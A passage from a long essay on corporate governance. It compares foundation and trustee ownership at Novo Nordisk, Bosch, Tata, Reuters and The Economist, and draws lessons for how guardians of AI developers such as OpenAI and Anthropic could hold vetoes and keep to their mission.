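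The clearest drawback of foundation ownership is slower growth. Børsting and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year and other companies by 6.7%. Over twelve years, a company would grow by about 76% at the first rate and more than double at the second. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid acquisitions that would dilute their control and are reluctant to borrow to pay for them. Slower growth would be a serious handicap for an AI developer that believes it must stay at the frontier to influence how the technology develops, though someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast might consider it a benefit.

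Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, used Danish data to examine whether foundations are patient owners. They found that foundation ownership was very stable compared with other kinds. Foundation-owned companies had less debt, scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment, and survived longer. They also replaced their managers less often. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023) notes that many observers read the shortening tenure of American chief executives as a sign of short-term thinking, which would make long tenure a healthy sign. But low turnover could equally mean that nobody removes managers who are doing badly.

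Hansmann and Thomsen instead asked which foundations do best. They compared foundations with each other because the foundation-owned companies in several Danish industries are much larger than any investor-owned rival, which makes a fair comparison between the two types difficult. For each of 110 companies, they built an index of how far its governance encouraged the foundation's directors to view the company as an outside owner would. An earlier version of the work, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called this quality managerial distance. It used 121 companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). Distance is greater when the foundation and the company have separate boards, when the company has other shareholders and a stock-exchange listing, and when the foundation has a charitable purpose that gives it goals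 beyond the company.

Companies with more distance performed better in both versions, and the later result held up under a range of statistical checks. Directors who do not also run the company may be harder for its managers to win over, or they may identify more strongly with their role as stand-ins for the founder. Hansmann and Thomsen think the second explanation is the more promising account of why foundation-owned companies do well, but their data cannot separate the two. Either explanation raises the same concern about OpenAI, whose Foundation and public benefit corporation had near-identical boards in 2025, which is close to the least distant arrangement possible.

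### How far to trust the evidence

These studies do not establish that foundation ownership causes good performance. Founders probably gave foundations companies that were already strong, and a sample that begins in 2000 leaves out any foundation-owned company that had collapsed by then. Kuhn and Thomsen came closest to a causal test in a second 2015 paper, which compared companies that changed to foundation ownership with similar companies that kept their old owners. They found no significant difference in performance afterwards. Taken at face value, this suggests that foundation ownership neither raises nor lowers profits. But few companies change to or from foundation ownership, and a small sample can easily miss a real effect.

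Another possible explanation, based on Swedish evidence, is that companies benefit from having any large, steady owner. Dzansi (2011), a study in Thomsen's review, covered 26 listed companies in which foundations held more than 20%. These companies invested more profitably than companies with scattered shareholders, but no more profitably than companies whose main owner was a family or an institution.

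Foundations can also be bad owners. After a 1990 law, Italy turned its public savings banks into companies and gave the shares to new charitable foundations. Local authorities chose most of the foundations' directors, directly or indirectly, and politicians came to dominate the boards. Thomsen cites research showing that the banks these foundations owned had more bad loans and less capital than other banks. This is a reason for caution about proposals to let governments appoint the guardians of AI developers.

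Much of the Danish research also comes from a small group of people with funding from the foundations they study. The 2018 article on long-term ownership did not initially disclose this funding. In *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added that nine enterprise foundations, including the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations, had helped fund the project. They said that the grant agreement guaranteed their scientific freedom and that nobody had interfered. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a further grant to Thomsen of about 1.05 million kroner.

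This does not make the findings wrong. Several are unflattering, such as the slow growth and the weak returns of small companies, and researchers who wanted to please their funders could have played these down. But Thomsen wrote or co-wrote most of the Danish studies and the review that summarises them, so the findings have fewer independent confirmations than there are studies.

### Holding on to the company

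The best-known example of patient foundation ownership is the development of the drug behind Ozempic and Wegovy. In the 1990s and 2000s, pharmaceutical companies were merging, and Novo Nordisk was losing market share to competitors such as Sanofi. Eldar and Ørberg recount that Novo Nordisk considered mergers with several larger companies. The Foundation's board would not give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave the Foundation significantly better off. Novo Nordisk kept working on GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone that regulates blood sugar and appetite. Several competitors had dropped similar projects because of severe side effects. The drugs succeeded, and Novo Nordisk became the largest pharmaceutical company in Europe.

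The Wellcome Trust, a British charity in a similar position, made the opposite choice. It controlled Wellcome plc, another successful drug company, but the company needed to reinvest its profits while the trust needed money for research grants. The trustees also worried about having all their wealth in one business. They sold their remaining shares to Glaxo in 1995, and today the trust is one of the richest charities in Europe. Both boards did what they thought was best for their charity. Novo Nordisk's choice looks wiser now than it did at the time because its drugs worked, and foundations that kept a company as it declined get less attention.

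### The 2025 board change

By 2025 Novo Nordisk was in trouble again. Its American rival Eli Lilly was selling a more effective weight-loss drug, and US pharmacies were selling cheaper copies of Novo Nordisk's own. Its share price had fallen by more than half since the middle of 2024. In May the company announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, chief executive since 2017, would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, his predecessor and now the Foundation's chair, began attending board meetings as an observer. A new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and soon announced about 9,000 job cuts.

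The Foundation then turned to the board, which had proposed to add some new skills while keeping a degree of continuity. The Foundation wanted much more extensive change, and the two sides could not agree. On 21 October Novo Nordisk announced that seven directors would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, was the only shareholder-elected director who would stay. Sørensen said the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. The Foundation controlled 77% of the votes, so its candidates were certain to win. On 14 November an extraordinary shareholders' meeting elected them, with Sørensen as chair.

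Critics objected that one man would now chair both the Foundation and the company it controls. All the independent directors elected by shareholders had left together, leaving fewer people to represent the other investors or challenge Sørensen. He had also led the company for sixteen years and had known Jørgensen as a senior colleague for much of that time, so he did not bring an outsider's perspective. Research by Hansmann and Thomsen gives the critics some support, because a shared chair reduces the distance between foundation and company, which the research associates with better performance. Sørensen replied that the situation was urgent and that he expected to stay only two or three years.

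The results so far provide little evidence about who was right. Novo Nordisk launched a pill version of Wegovy in the United States in January 2026, but its scientists had developed the pill under the old board. In February the company forecast that sales and operating profit would fall by 5% to 13% in 2026 at constant exchange rates, mainly because of lower American prices and stronger competition. Those problems also began under the old board. The first accounts to cover a full year under the new board are due in early 2027.

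The episode is clearer evidence about control. The Foundation removed a board and the removal held, whereas the chief executive dismissed by OpenAI's non-profit directors in 2023 was reinstated. Part of the reason is that Novo Nordisk's value lies largely in patents and factories, which employees cannot take to a competitor. The Foundation also wanted sales and the share price to recover, as most other shareholders did, so investors who disputed its method had no reason to oppose its aim. The episode does not show whether a foundation would, or could, replace a board whose profitable decisions were causing harm.

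### Holding a business for income or for its mission

Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two kinds of non-profit owner, which helps explain why this gap matters. Some non-profits control a business to earn income for charity. The business competes like any other and may have no social purpose of its own. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Rolex and Ikea belong to this group. Others control a business so that the business itself will carry out their mission. Greyston Bakery in the United States, for example, belongs to a foundation and hires people without interviews or background checks, because its purpose is to employ people whom other companies reject.

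When a foundation owns a business for income, the danger is that the money never reaches the charity, as happened in Denmark before 1984. Outside investors increase that danger because they may want to reinvest profits that the foundation needs for its grants, though both sides want the business to be profitable. A non-profit that owns a business to serve its mission faces a different danger, which is that the business pursues profit and neglects the mission. Outside investors are a greater threat in this case because every sacrifice for the mission costs them money. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the law should therefore focus less on a non-profit's ties to its founder and more on its ties to investors in the business.

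Eldar and Ørberg use OpenAI before its reorganisation as their main example of a business held for its mission. They regard the events of 2023 as proof that independence from investors is not enough, since the non-profit's board was formally independent of Microsoft and still gave way to it. They recommend that an outside body certify that such businesses are keeping to their purpose, or that a public regulator monitor them if the purpose is too vague to certify. They concede that the responsible use of AI is one of the purposes that are hard to measure.

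They wrote most of the article before the 2025 reorganisation but comment on it in a note. In their view, OpenAI appears to have moved towards the income model. Investors' profits are no longer capped, the Foundation now owns shares, and its charitable work centres on funding health, disease research and protection against the dangers of AI. In a later article for Bloomberg Law, they argue that OpenAI increasingly resembles a European enterprise foundation, while Anthropic's governance centres more on its mission, according to Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations*.

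This is only partly right, and OpenAI is better understood as a hybrid. The OpenAI Foundation can still stop the release of a model, and the 2025 undertakings put safety ahead of shareholders' returns, whereas Carlsberg's foundation has no comparable duty to restrain its brewery. Eldar and Ørberg allow for hybrids and give the clothing company Patagonia as an example, but there a purpose trust holds the votes and looks after the environmental mission, while a separate non-profit receives the profits. At OpenAI a single foundation does both. If its safety committee halts an important model, the foundation's shares will probably lose value, leaving less money for medical research. Its directors will therefore face a conflict that Anthropic's trustees, who have no claim on profits, do not.

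The good Danish record applies only partly to OpenAI. It is evidence that a foundation can control a large, research-heavy company for decades without ruining it, and that investors will buy the shares. It offers almost no evidence on whether a foundation will give up profit for safety, because Danish foundations have rarely had to choose between them. The closest European examples are the foundations that control DNV in Norway and Lloyd's Register in Britain, companies that inspect and certify ships and energy installations. Even there, profit conflicts only mildly with safety, because customers pay these companies to be strict.

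Most of the successful Danish companies sell patented medicines or well-known consumer brands, and their steady income means they seldom have to raise money from outsiders, whereas AI developers do so constantly. Pisani adds that the Danish form depends on high social trust, favourable taxes and founders willing to give up a fortune, and Thomsen doubts that it would work without good governance in the surrounding society. American tax law also stops most private foundations from controlling a company. The OpenAI non-profit avoided that restriction by qualifying as a public charity, a category that faces far less supervision.

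A developer could still copy some features. It could bar anyone from sitting on the boards of both the foundation and the company, and could give the foundation a fixed right to appoint directors instead of shares with extra votes. It could not create an equivalent of the Danish Business Authority on its own. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the closest equivalents, but their task is harder. The Danish authority can compare a foundation's grants with its income, whereas an attorney general would have to judge whether OpenAI's directors had ignored profit when they decided that a model was safe to release.

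## Bosch, Tata and control by trustees

The Novo Nordisk Foundation both receives its company's profits and controls the votes. Bosch, the German maker of car parts, power tools and household appliances, gives those two roles to separate bodies, so the people in control have no claim on the profits. At Tata, India's most valuable conglomerate, charitable trusts own most of the holding company but rely heavily on the directors they nominate to its board. At both Bosch and Tata, the trustees choose their own successors. Bosch's trustees have kept any disagreements private, but Tata's have fallen out so badly that two of the trusts sued the company they control in November 2026.

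### How Bosch separates votes from profits

Robert Bosch founded the company in Stuttgart in 1886 and died in 1942. His will outlined three possible ownership structures and left the choice to his executors, according to the website stewards.gr. They put the present structure into effect in 1964. A charity, now called Robert Bosch Stiftung, acquired most of the heirs' shares, and the voting rights went to a separate partnership, now called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand ("industrial trust"). Bosch (2026) gives the current division of shares and votes.

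| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, the charity | 94% | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, the trustees | Practically none | 93% |
| The Bosch family and its non-profit company | 5% | 7% |
| Bosch itself | 1% | None |

Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) describes how the Bosch family arranged to transfer about 7.4% of the company's capital to two non-profit bodies. The family kept 0.001%, which carries about 7% of the votes, or roughly 7,000 times its share of the capital.

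The split suits both the charity and the company. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that the foundation, as a charitable institution, does not engage in corporate activity. It quotes Hans Merkle, who ran Bosch in 1972, as saying that the foundation could work for the common good without calling the company's business practices into question. The split also protects the company from a charity that might want higher dividends to fund its grants, but it leaves a foundation devoted partly to public health with no say in how Bosch behaves.

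The Industrietreuhand's partners are mostly former Bosch executives and senior outsiders from business and science. They choose new partners themselves. Merkle and two later chief executives, Hermann Scholl and Franz Fehrenbach, each became a managing partner after running the company. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, a former finance chief, followed Fehrenbach in 2022 and also became chair of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. These trustees know the business well, but they often have to judge strategies that they or their former colleagues began. The Danish research on managerial distance suggests that this closeness has drawbacks.

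Bosch describes the Industrietreuhand's task as safeguarding the company's long-term existence and especially its financial independence. The trustees can refuse a takeover or support an investment that will take fifteen years to pay off, but their stated task does not include restraining the company when its products do harm, which an AI developer's guardian would need to do. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision, because some of the diesel engine controls it had supplied to carmakers contained software that cheated emissions tests. The trustees had no dividends to gain from those sales, but managers and engineers still had customers to please and targets to meet.

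### Profits and jobs in German foundation-owned firms

Herrmann and Franke (2002), in *Performance and Policy of Foundation-owned Firms in Germany*, compared foundation-owned firms with listed corporations. The foundation-owned firms performed slightly better, contrary to the theory that firms without owners do badly. They also used more labour, produced less per worker and paid lower salaries.

Draheim and Franke (2017) compared foundation-owned firms with similar family firms, separating those with co-determination from those without. The study was published in 2018 as *Employee Orientation and Financial Performance of Foundation Owned Firms*. The foundation-owned firms performed slightly worse. They were more labour-intensive and financed themselves more cautiously, but their wages, hiring and firing were about the same. Draheim and Franke conclude that employees have more influence where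 no owner expects to receive the profits. Co-determination had similar effects, except on financing.

The two results on profit may be compatible. A family with its fortune in a company has strong reason to watch the managers, while the scattered shareholders of a listed corporation have little, and foundation-owned firms may fall between the two. However, the studies are fifteen years apart, and both differences are small.

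Average returns can hide differences between weak and strong firms. Draheim and Heiler (2017), in *Foundation Owned Firms*, therefore compared the returns on assets of foundation-owned and other firms across the distribution, from the weakest to the strongest. They found no gap among weak firms, but strong firms earned more without a foundation owner, partly because foundation-owned firms took less risk. This is a concern for a leading AI developer, which competes by making very large and uncertain investments. The Danish results point the other way for large companies, so it is not certain that foundation ownership lowers returns. These comparisons also cover foundation ownership in general, not Bosch's particular arrangement.

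### Steward-ownership and the veto share

Few founders have a fortune to put into a foundation, and fewer want to set up two separate bodies. Since the 2010s, a movement that began in Germany has offered founders a simpler version of the Bosch idea, which it calls steward-ownership. People who work in the company or are close to it hold the votes as stewards and cannot sell them for a profit. The company's earnings go toward its purpose after investors have received an agreed return and founders have received a limited reward.

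An ordinary German limited company cannot easily bind itself to these rules. Its shareholders can normally change the articles, the company's internal constitution, with three-quarters of the votes, so a promise never to sell the company lasts only as long as they want to keep it. The Purpose Foundation, a body that promotes steward-ownership, solves this problem by holding a veto share, typically with 1% of the votes. The articles require its consent to any sale and any change to the steward-ownership rules, so it can block a sale even if stewards with the other 99% all vote for it. The stewards can outvote the foundation on every other matter, and it leaves the business to them.

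Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate work, adopted the model in 2018. Its founder, Christian Kroll, and his co-owner, Tim Schumacher, gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it.

The veto share is a golden share held by a private party, and it works because its purpose is so narrow. A sale is public and requires legal documents, so the holder can tell when to object without technical staff or access to the laboratory. But a veto over a sale would not stop an independent developer from releasing a dangerous model. A veto could also protect another guardian's powers. Other people can vote away the powers of Anthropic's trust, for example, and an outside foundation with a veto over such changes could block them. The developer would then depend on that foundation to remain honest and solvent, and the same foundation might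 hold vetoes over many other companies.

Supporters in Germany want a legal form that needs no outside veto. A group of law professors published a draft for one in 2020 and a revised version in 2024. They call it a *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, a company with locked assets. Its members would have votes but could never distribute the profits or reserves among themselves, and members who left would get back only what they had paid in. No majority could remove the lock. The coalition elected in 2021 promised to introduce such a form but collapsed before it did so. The coalition that took office in 2025 made the same promise, but the form remains a proposal. Associations of family businesses have opposed it, arguing that foundations already meet the need and that managers would face too little control without owners.

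### Tata's trusts and their nominees

Two sons of Jamsetji Tata, who founded the Tata group in 1868, left much of their wealth to charitable trusts. Mint's *Tata Sons feud draws Rahul Gandhi, Nirmala Sitharaman into public spat* reports that seven trusts now own 65.9% of Tata Sons, the holding company. The Sir Dorabji Tata Trust has 27.98%, the Sir Ratan Tata Trust 23.56% and five smaller trusts the rest. The largest outside owner is the Mistry family's Shapoorji Pallonji group, with 18.38%. Tata Sons oversees 26 listed companies, worth a combined $277 billion in March 2026.

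The trusts both receive dividends and vote, so Tata does not separate the two as Bosch does. Shareholders do not run the company in India, just as they do not in America, and the trusts' influence over board decisions comes from the articles of Tata Sons, which Business Standard's *Tata Sons power tussle* sets out. Under Article 104B, the trusts may nominate a third of the directors while they together own at least 40% of the ordinary shares. Under Article 121, a board decision needs the support of a majority of the trusts' nominees at the meeting as well as the usual majority of the board. On a board of nine with three nominees, two nominees could therefore block a proposal that the other seven directors supported.

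### The removal of Cyrus Mistry

In 2012 Cyrus Mistry, a member of the Shapoorji Pallonji family, succeeded Ratan Tata as chairman of Tata Sons, while Ratan Tata continued to lead the main trusts. In October 2016, after the two men's relationship broke down, the board replaced Mistry with Ratan Tata as interim chairman. Shareholders removed Mistry as a director the following February.

Two Mistry family companies went to the company law tribunal under India's legal protections for minority shareholders against oppression. They complained in part that the trusts' special rights had let Ratan Tata direct the company from outside. The tribunal dismissed the case, but in December 2019 an appeal tribunal found Mistry's removal illegal and ordered his reinstatement. Three Supreme Court judges set that order aside in March 2021 (Gaur, 2021, *Chronicles of Tata-Mistry*). The court also rejected the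 appeal tribunal's attempt to restrict Article 75, which lets Tata Sons force a shareholder to transfer its shares (*Tata Consultancy Services Limited versus Cyrus Investments Pvt. Ltd. and Ors*, 2021).

The judgment recognised the trust nominees' voting rights under Articles 104B and 121. It is good evidence that a court will uphold a guardian's rights when they are written into a company's constitution, even if an investor with 18% of the shares objects. In 2016, however, the trusts and most of the board wanted the same thing, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when the trusts oppose the board, or when the trusts' nominees disagree with each other.

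### The trustees divide

Ratan Tata died in October 2024, and the trustees chose his half-brother, Noel Tata, to lead the trusts. Within a year the trustees had split. Millennium Post's *Tata Trusts infighting roils group, ends in uneasy truce* places Noel Tata, Venu Srinivasan and Vijay Singh on one side, and Mehli Mistry, Darius Khambata and two others on the other. Mistry's group complained that the trusts' nominees on the Tata Sons board had not kept it informed about major decisions, including Tata Motors' €3.8 billion purchase of the truck maker Iveco. On 11 September 2025 four trustees refused to renew Singh as a nominee. Noel Tata's side then stopped Mistry from joining the board.

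Noel Tata's side won the next dispute, over whether to renew Mistry's term as a trustee of the two largest trusts. The term expired on 28 October, and renewal would have made him a trustee for life. A majority voted against it, according to Outlook Business' *Why Mehli Mistry Ultimately Had to Step Down from Tata Trusts*. Days later, the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust appointed Noel Tata's 32-year-old son, Neville, and a former head of the Tata company Titan (Outlook Business' *Noel Tata Strengthens Grip on Tata Trusts*).

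The alliances did not last. India's central bank classes Tata Sons as a large finance company, and such companies must list their shares on a stock exchange. The trustees had unanimously opposed a listing, but in April 2026 Srinivasan and Singh supported one, and Khambata, who had opposed Noel Tata a year earlier, criticised them. Free Press Journal's *Tata Trusts Rift Deepens* reports that he argued a listing would expose Tata Sons to shareholders who want quick returns and make it harder to rescue struggling group companies. According to Mathew's *Tata power tussle*, Srinivasan and Singh replied that the trusts would keep their shares and dividends, and pointed to Novo Nordisk as a listed company that a foundation still controls.

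The trustees also disagreed about N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons since 2017. According to Srinivasan and Singh, trustees of the two largest trusts unanimously recommended a third term for him in July 2025, and the proposal stalled in February 2026 after one trust's membership changed. In August he announced he would leave, citing Noel Tata's opposition. On 17 September the board persuaded him to stay. Srinivasan and three other directors voted in favour, Noel Tata voted against, and Chandrasekaran abstained, according to the lawsuits described in Hindustan Times' *Bombay HC refuses to stall Tata Sons board meet*.

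The board voted four to one in favour, but the trusts' two nominees split one to one. The trusts argue that a majority of two nominees is two, so the decision failed under Article 121. Tata Sons argues that the article also provides for a casting vote, which the director chairing the meeting used to break the tie, and that without one a single nominee could paralyse the company. One lawyer told Business Standard that the trusts' reading better fits the clause's protective purpose.

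The trustees partly caused the tie. Until September 2025 they had three nominees on the board, Noel Tata, Srinivasan and Singh. They then removed Singh and did not agree on a replacement. Had he stayed, he would probably have voted with Srinivasan, and the reappointment would have passed by two nominees to one, with Noel Tata opposed.

The Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and a smaller trust sued in the Bombay High Court. On 27 November the judge refused to stop the next board meeting but made its decisions subject to the outcome of the case, which he will next hear on 21 January 2027 (Hindustan Times' *Bombay High Court allows Tata Sons meet*). Three days later the board used a casting vote again, this time to approve a listing plan. An executive told Hindustan Times that five of the six directors supported the plan and Noel Tata opposed it (*Tata Sons gets board approval for listing*).

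### Who can intervene when trustees disagree

Tata's trusts hold two-thirds of the shares, which would normally let them call a shareholders' meeting and replace the board, but they cannot because a regulator has stopped one of them from meeting. Maharashtra, where the trusts are based, now limits trustees with permanent terms to a quarter of a trust's board, which allows only one on a six-member board like the Sir Ratan Tata Trust's (The Hitavada's *Mah State Charity Commissioner directs Tata Trusts board to defer today’s meet* (2026)). Srinivasan and a lawyer complained that the trust was breaking this rule, and on 15 May 2026 the state's Charity Commissioner ordered the trust to postpone a meeting due the next day (Lokmat Times' *Maharashtra Charity Commissioner stops Tata Trusts meeting over board composition row* (2026)).

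The trust still could not meet months later. Under Tata Sons' rules, this means the trusts collectively cannot call a shareholders' meeting, according to Business Standard's *Inside the Tata Sons power struggle*. The trust's inability to meet also contributed to the annual meeting being adjourned in August, Financial Express' *Tata rift* reports. A limit on permanent trustees is a sensible check on a body that selects its own members, but enforcing it here weakened the majority owner just as the board was defying that owner.

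Ministers have applied pressure without formally intervening in the dispute. In October 2025 the home and finance ministers met leaders of the trusts and Tata Sons and urged them to restore stability. A year later the government reportedly obtained assurances that the dispute would not delay $14 billion of investment in semiconductors and electronics, but said it had no plans to intervene. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, asked both sides to settle the matter themselves (Mint's *Tata Trusts vs Tata Sons*). The central bank has had more effect than either minister, although its listing rule is meant to protect the financial system rather than the trusts' charitable purposes.

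People inside a trust are well placed to notice misconduct, but they can lose their standing to complain if they are removed. Mehli Mistry is challenging his removal from one of the smaller trusts, which argues that he cannot object because he is no longer a trustee. He replies that trustees could then remove any dissenter and escape scrutiny of their later actions, according to ETV Bharat's *Tata Sons Battle* (2026). He also argues that some of those who voted against him were ineligible, because the trust's 1923 deed requires trustees to be practising Zoroastrians. His case depends on a regulator agreeing to hear a former trustee.

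Bosch has no regulator with comparable powers. Because Robert Bosch Stiftung is legally a limited company, the authorities that supervise German foundations do not oversee it, though the tax office checks that it remains charitable. The Industrietreuhand is a private partnership, so if its partners disagreed, they would have to rely on their own agreement and the civil courts. No dispute has become public, which may mean that the partners choose their successors well or that outsiders would not hear about a quarrel.

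One clear advantage of Bosch's design is that the partners exercise 93% of the votes through a single body, so they have to settle their differences before they vote. Tata's trusts depend on the individual directors they nominate, who can bring a dispute among trustees to the board, where other directors can exploit it. These nominees also owe duties to Tata Sons. Srinivasan and Singh argue that the nominees therefore need not follow the trusts' wishes or vote together. If so, even united trustees could not count on their veto. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust likewise owe duties to the company.

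A developer that wants its guardian to hold a veto would do better to give the veto directly to the guardian than to the directors the guardian nominates. An odd number of trustees prevents ties only while every seat is full, so the documents should name someone outside the company to fill a vacancy or break a tie if the trustees cannot agree. They should also specify who may call a shareholders' meeting and vote the guardian's shares if a court or regulator suspends the guardian.

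## Reuters, The Economist and the founders' share

When the news agency Reuters first sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave its trustees a veto through a founders' share. This resembles the golden shares that some governments hold in companies, but it belongs to private trustees. The trustees of *The Economist*, a London weekly, must consent to the choice of its editor and to certain sales of its shares. Both groups of trustees can overrule investors on a few questions and leave the rest of the business to its directors.

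The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that only one company before OpenAI and Anthropic, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, had guardians with the power to override investors, and that those guardians failed. The British trustees are a good test of that claim.

### One share against a bidder

The principles that Reuters' trustees protect predate the founders' share. In 1941 Reuters' owner, the Press Association, wanted to sell half the company to other newspaper proprietors, while censorship and propaganda threatened news organisations around the world. The shareholders signed an agreement that bound Reuters to act with integrity, independence and freedom from bias, according to a history by the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018). There are now five of these Trust Principles. The first forbids Reuters to pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction.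 Others require unbiased and reliable news and, less obviously, every effort to keep the business in a leading position.

By 1984 Reuters belonged to newspaper groups in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and an ordinary flotation would have let anyone buy control. The owners created the Reuters Founders Share Company to hold a single share, and made its directors the trustees. The share let the trustees limit any investor to 15% of Reuters and veto certain changes to its constitution. An investor who exceeded the limit would lose the votes on that holding until Reuters' board sold the excess.

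The share can also outvote everyone else. Thomson Reuters' *Restated Articles of Incorporation*, drafted for the company that a merger created in 2008, let the trustees add a hundred times the other shareholders' votes once any investor reaches 15% without the trustees' approval. Suppose the company has 100 million shares and a bidder owns 40 million without that approval. The bidder votes for a resolution, and the other shareholders cast 25 million votes for it and 35 million against. It would normally pass by 65 million to 35 million. But the trustees can add 2,500 million votes in favour and 3,500 million against, so that it fails by 3,535 million to 2,565 million. At this stage the trustees make the majority among the other shareholders decisive rather than imposing a view of their own.

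The trustees have a stronger power when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has reached 30% or is trying to. If they think the extra votes are not enough to uphold the Trust Principles, they can send the company a formal notice, and the founders' share then normally carries enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution. Nobody can challenge the notice by arguing that the trustees had no reasonable basis for it. The share pays no dividend, and the trustees need the board's approval to transfer it.

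These very strong powers apply only to an event that may never happen. In ordinary times the trustees hold at least two meetings a year, receive reports and visit news bureaux. Thomson Reuters must let them consult its board before appointing or removing the editor-in-chief, but it does not need their consent. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, then their chairman, told former staff that the trustees did not judge complaints but tried to maintain a dialogue, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014).

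There are between 14 and 18 trustees, mostly from politics, diplomacy, the media and business. New trustees are proposed by a nomination committee made up of five existing trustees, two judges of the European Court of Human Rights, two representatives of Thomson Reuters' board, and members from press associations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The trustees make the final appointment and choose their own chairman, as they did when Stephen Toope took over in January (Thomson Reuters (2026)). This is still self-selection, but outsiders consider the candidates first, which does not happen at the OpenAI Foundation as far as is publicly known.

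The press associations also help solve the problem of who enforces a company's purpose. In a deed renewed in 2018, Thomson Reuters and the trustees both promised the associations that they would use their best endeavours to uphold the Trust Principles. The associations' members are newspapers that depend on Reuters for news, so they have a reason to object if its standards slip, and the deed gives them a contract to rely on.

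### The Thomson merger

Reuters faced several attacks on its independence after the flotation, and the trustees say they defeated them by refusing to relax the 15% limit. In 2007, however, they were willing to accept an offer for Reuters from Thomson, a Canadian information group. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, would own a majority of the combined business, clearly putting Reuters in the hands of one interest.

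The trustees gave several reasons for supporting the deal. The Thomson family had owned many newspapers and had a reputation for leaving them editorially independent. Woodbridge said that the Trust Principles more or less described how it already did business, and it was willing to sign legal undertakings. The trustees also concluded that the merger would help secure Reuters' finances. Pehr Gyllenhammar, their chairman at the time, said publicly that Reuters' future took precedence over the principles, which would mean nothing if the company could not continue on its own.

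In return, Woodbridge agreed to use its votes to support the Trust Principles. The trustees examine how it intends to vote on each shareholders' resolution and can require it to vote differently if they find a conflict with the principles. Woodbridge needs the trustees' consent to transfer its shares to anyone who has not accepted the principles. It is exempt from the 15% threshold only while the Thomson family controls it. If its holding falls to 35% or below, the founders' share regains its earlier rights.

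The main criticism of the trustees is that they waived their first principle for a buyer they liked. Before the merger closed in April 2008, they could stop anyone from taking control, but afterwards they could only hold one controlling family to a contract. The founders' share has no decisive votes as long as approved shareholders hold a majority and use it as they promised. If Woodbridge, the family's holding company, breaks its promise, the trustees have to notice and then show that a vote conflicts with very broad principles.

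A reasonable defence is that the fifth principle requires Reuters to maintain its leading position, so a weak but independent Reuters might have failed its mission too. The agency still had about 2,500 journalists in nearly 200 locations a decade later. But the family might have kept a strong news service without any undertakings, so the agency's size is weak evidence that the protections worked.

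An AI developer's guardian could also use the argument about survival. A developer that runs short of money could tell its trustees that it will fail without a new controlling investor, and that a failed company cannot make AI safer. The trustees would probably find it hard to refuse, particularly if the investor seemed responsible.

Later requests followed a similar pattern. The trustees supported the end of Thomson Reuters' London listing (The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009)). In 2018 they supported the sale of 55% of its financial data business to funds run by Blackstone, a US private equity firm. They also agreed to two changes to the Trust Principles (The Baron's *Trust Principles* (2018)). The first and third principles had covered the whole group in the 2008 draft, but by the end of 2018 they covered only Reuters. The change to the first principle was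 presumably unavoidable, because that principle barred any single interest from controlling the group's businesses and Blackstone's funds were buying a majority of one.

In exchange, the trustees got a 30-year commitment from the data business to buy news from Reuters. Thomson Reuters also now needs their consent to sell Reuters or make any material acquisition or disposal within it. Over ten years, a broad principle about ownership had narrowed, while the trustees had gained more precise rights over the news agency.

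### The Economist's trustees

The trustees of *The Economist* make decisions more regularly, because they must consent to the appointment of the editor. They must also consent to the appointment of the chairman of the Economist Group, its parent company, and to some share sales. The four trustees in 2015 included Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the British civil service, and Virginia Bottomley, a former cabinet minister.

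The trustees can reject a candidate for editor imposed by a powerful shareholder, but in practice people inside the company largely decide whom the trustees consider and when. Tani (2026) reports in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* that the current editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, intended to present the trustees with several strong candidates to succeed her. The company's board then asked her to stay two years beyond the customary ten.

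The Economist Group's share classes give further protection. Pearson, an education publisher that also owned the *Financial Times*, held half of the company from 1928 but did not control it, because its B shares elected fewer directors than the A shares owned by the Cadbury, Rothschild and Schroder families, among others (Family Capital, 2015).

In August 2015, Pearson decided to sell its stake in The Economist Group. Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, already held 4.7% of the group and bought shares equal to another 30% (Exor, 2015). The group bought back Pearson's remaining 20% for £182 million, which reduced the number of shares outstanding and raised Exor's holding to 43.4%. On the announced terms, Exor paid about £36 for each ordinary share and £47 for each B share, roughly 31% more, presumably because the B shares carried the right to elect directors.

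The trustees could bargain because part of the sale needed their consent. They approved it unanimously, but on condition that shareholders accepted new limits on any single owner, according to The Economist's *A new chapter* (2015). Shareholders had to approve the deal by a 75% majority. Under the new limits, no shareholder can cast more than 20% of the votes or own more than half of the shares. Exor therefore has less than half the voting power that its stake would otherwise carry. Shareholders acting together count as one for the voting limit, so Exor cannot avoid it through a pact with an ally.

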